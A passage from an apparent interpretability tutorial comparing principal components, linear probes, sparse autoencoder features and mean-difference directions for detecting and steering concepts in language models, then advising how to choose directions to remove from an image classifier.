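Principal components did poorly in a large comparison of methods for language models. For each of 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested in *AXBENCH* whether each method could find a direction that detects the concept in a text. They also steered the model by adding each direction to its activations, and rated how well it wrote about the concept while still giving a fluent, relevant answer. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5, and the highest possible steering score is 2.

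| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

None of these came close to simply asking the model to write about the concept, which scored 0.894 for steering.

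PCA scored low partly because Wu and colleagues ran it only on texts that contained the concept. Its first component therefore captures variation within that class and misses whatever those texts have in common. The best-scoring direction, the difference between the class averages, captures variation between classes. The gap between PCA's 0.652 and this direction's 0.942 therefore mostly shows the importance of choosing the right covariance matrix.

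That can't be the whole explanation, because running PCA on all the texts together made no significant difference. Topic or style may account for more variance than the concept does. A component's sign is also arbitrary, which could lower its detection score for some concepts.

The two autoencoder rows show that a dictionary can contain a good feature whose name describes it poorly. Using labelled texts to choose features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The probe was excellent at detection but worse than PCA at steering, as we might expect if the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the one along which the model writes it.

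The benchmark tests adding a direction in a language model, so its results are weak evidence about removing one from an image classifier. Barez and colleagues also cite results in which PCA beats sparse autoencoders at finding where a model represents something, although PCA generally trails simple methods that use labels.

### Choosing what to remove

| Part to remove | Cost | Stability | What a changed prediction means |
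|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | None beyond running the network | Fixed for a given network | The network needed something this neuron carries, possibly one of several features |
| Principal component | One matrix decomposition | High, if there are enough images and the variances differ | It needed the variation along this direction, which may mix features |
| Singular vector split by clustering | Decomposition, slopes for each class, and clustering | Depends on how finely the clustering divides the images | It needed something that a group of similar images shares |
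| Sparse autoencoder feature | Training a large dictionary | Can change with the seed and settings | It needed this feature even with all the others still present |
| Block of directions | Training, and choosing a block size | The axes inside a block are arbitrary | It needed the concept in some form |
| Channels from a contribution mode | Hours of slope calculations, then minutes of training | Similar across seeds when grouped by class | It needed these channels for the target class, including anything else they carry |
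| Difference between averages | Labelled images | High, if there are enough balanced images | It needed something that differs on average between the two sets |

Principal components are probably the best choice for a first look at an unfamiliar classifier. They need no labels, and the experimenter knows exactly how much variance each removal takes away, which makes matched controls easy to build. Removing several components also takes away exactly the sum of their separate variances. This may not be true of dictionary features, because their scores can be correlated.

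For a known feature, such as stripes, it makes more sense to label some images and use the difference between averages, or LEACE if the feature must be removed completely. A sparse autoencoder is worth training when a component keeps failing its naming tests because it mixes features. If a component fails the split-half check but the plane around it passes, a block or group of components is the better unit. If the leading components have no effect on the logits, contributions will identify the parts that do.

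Using two methods on the same layer is also a useful check. Suppose a stripe component and a stripe feature from a sparse autoencoder have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and removing either one makes the classifier label the same zebra images as horses. The result then probably doesn't depend on PCA's requirement that components be orthogonal, or on one training run of the autoencoder. If only removing the autoencoder feature changes the labels, comparing the two directions would show what the component added or left out.
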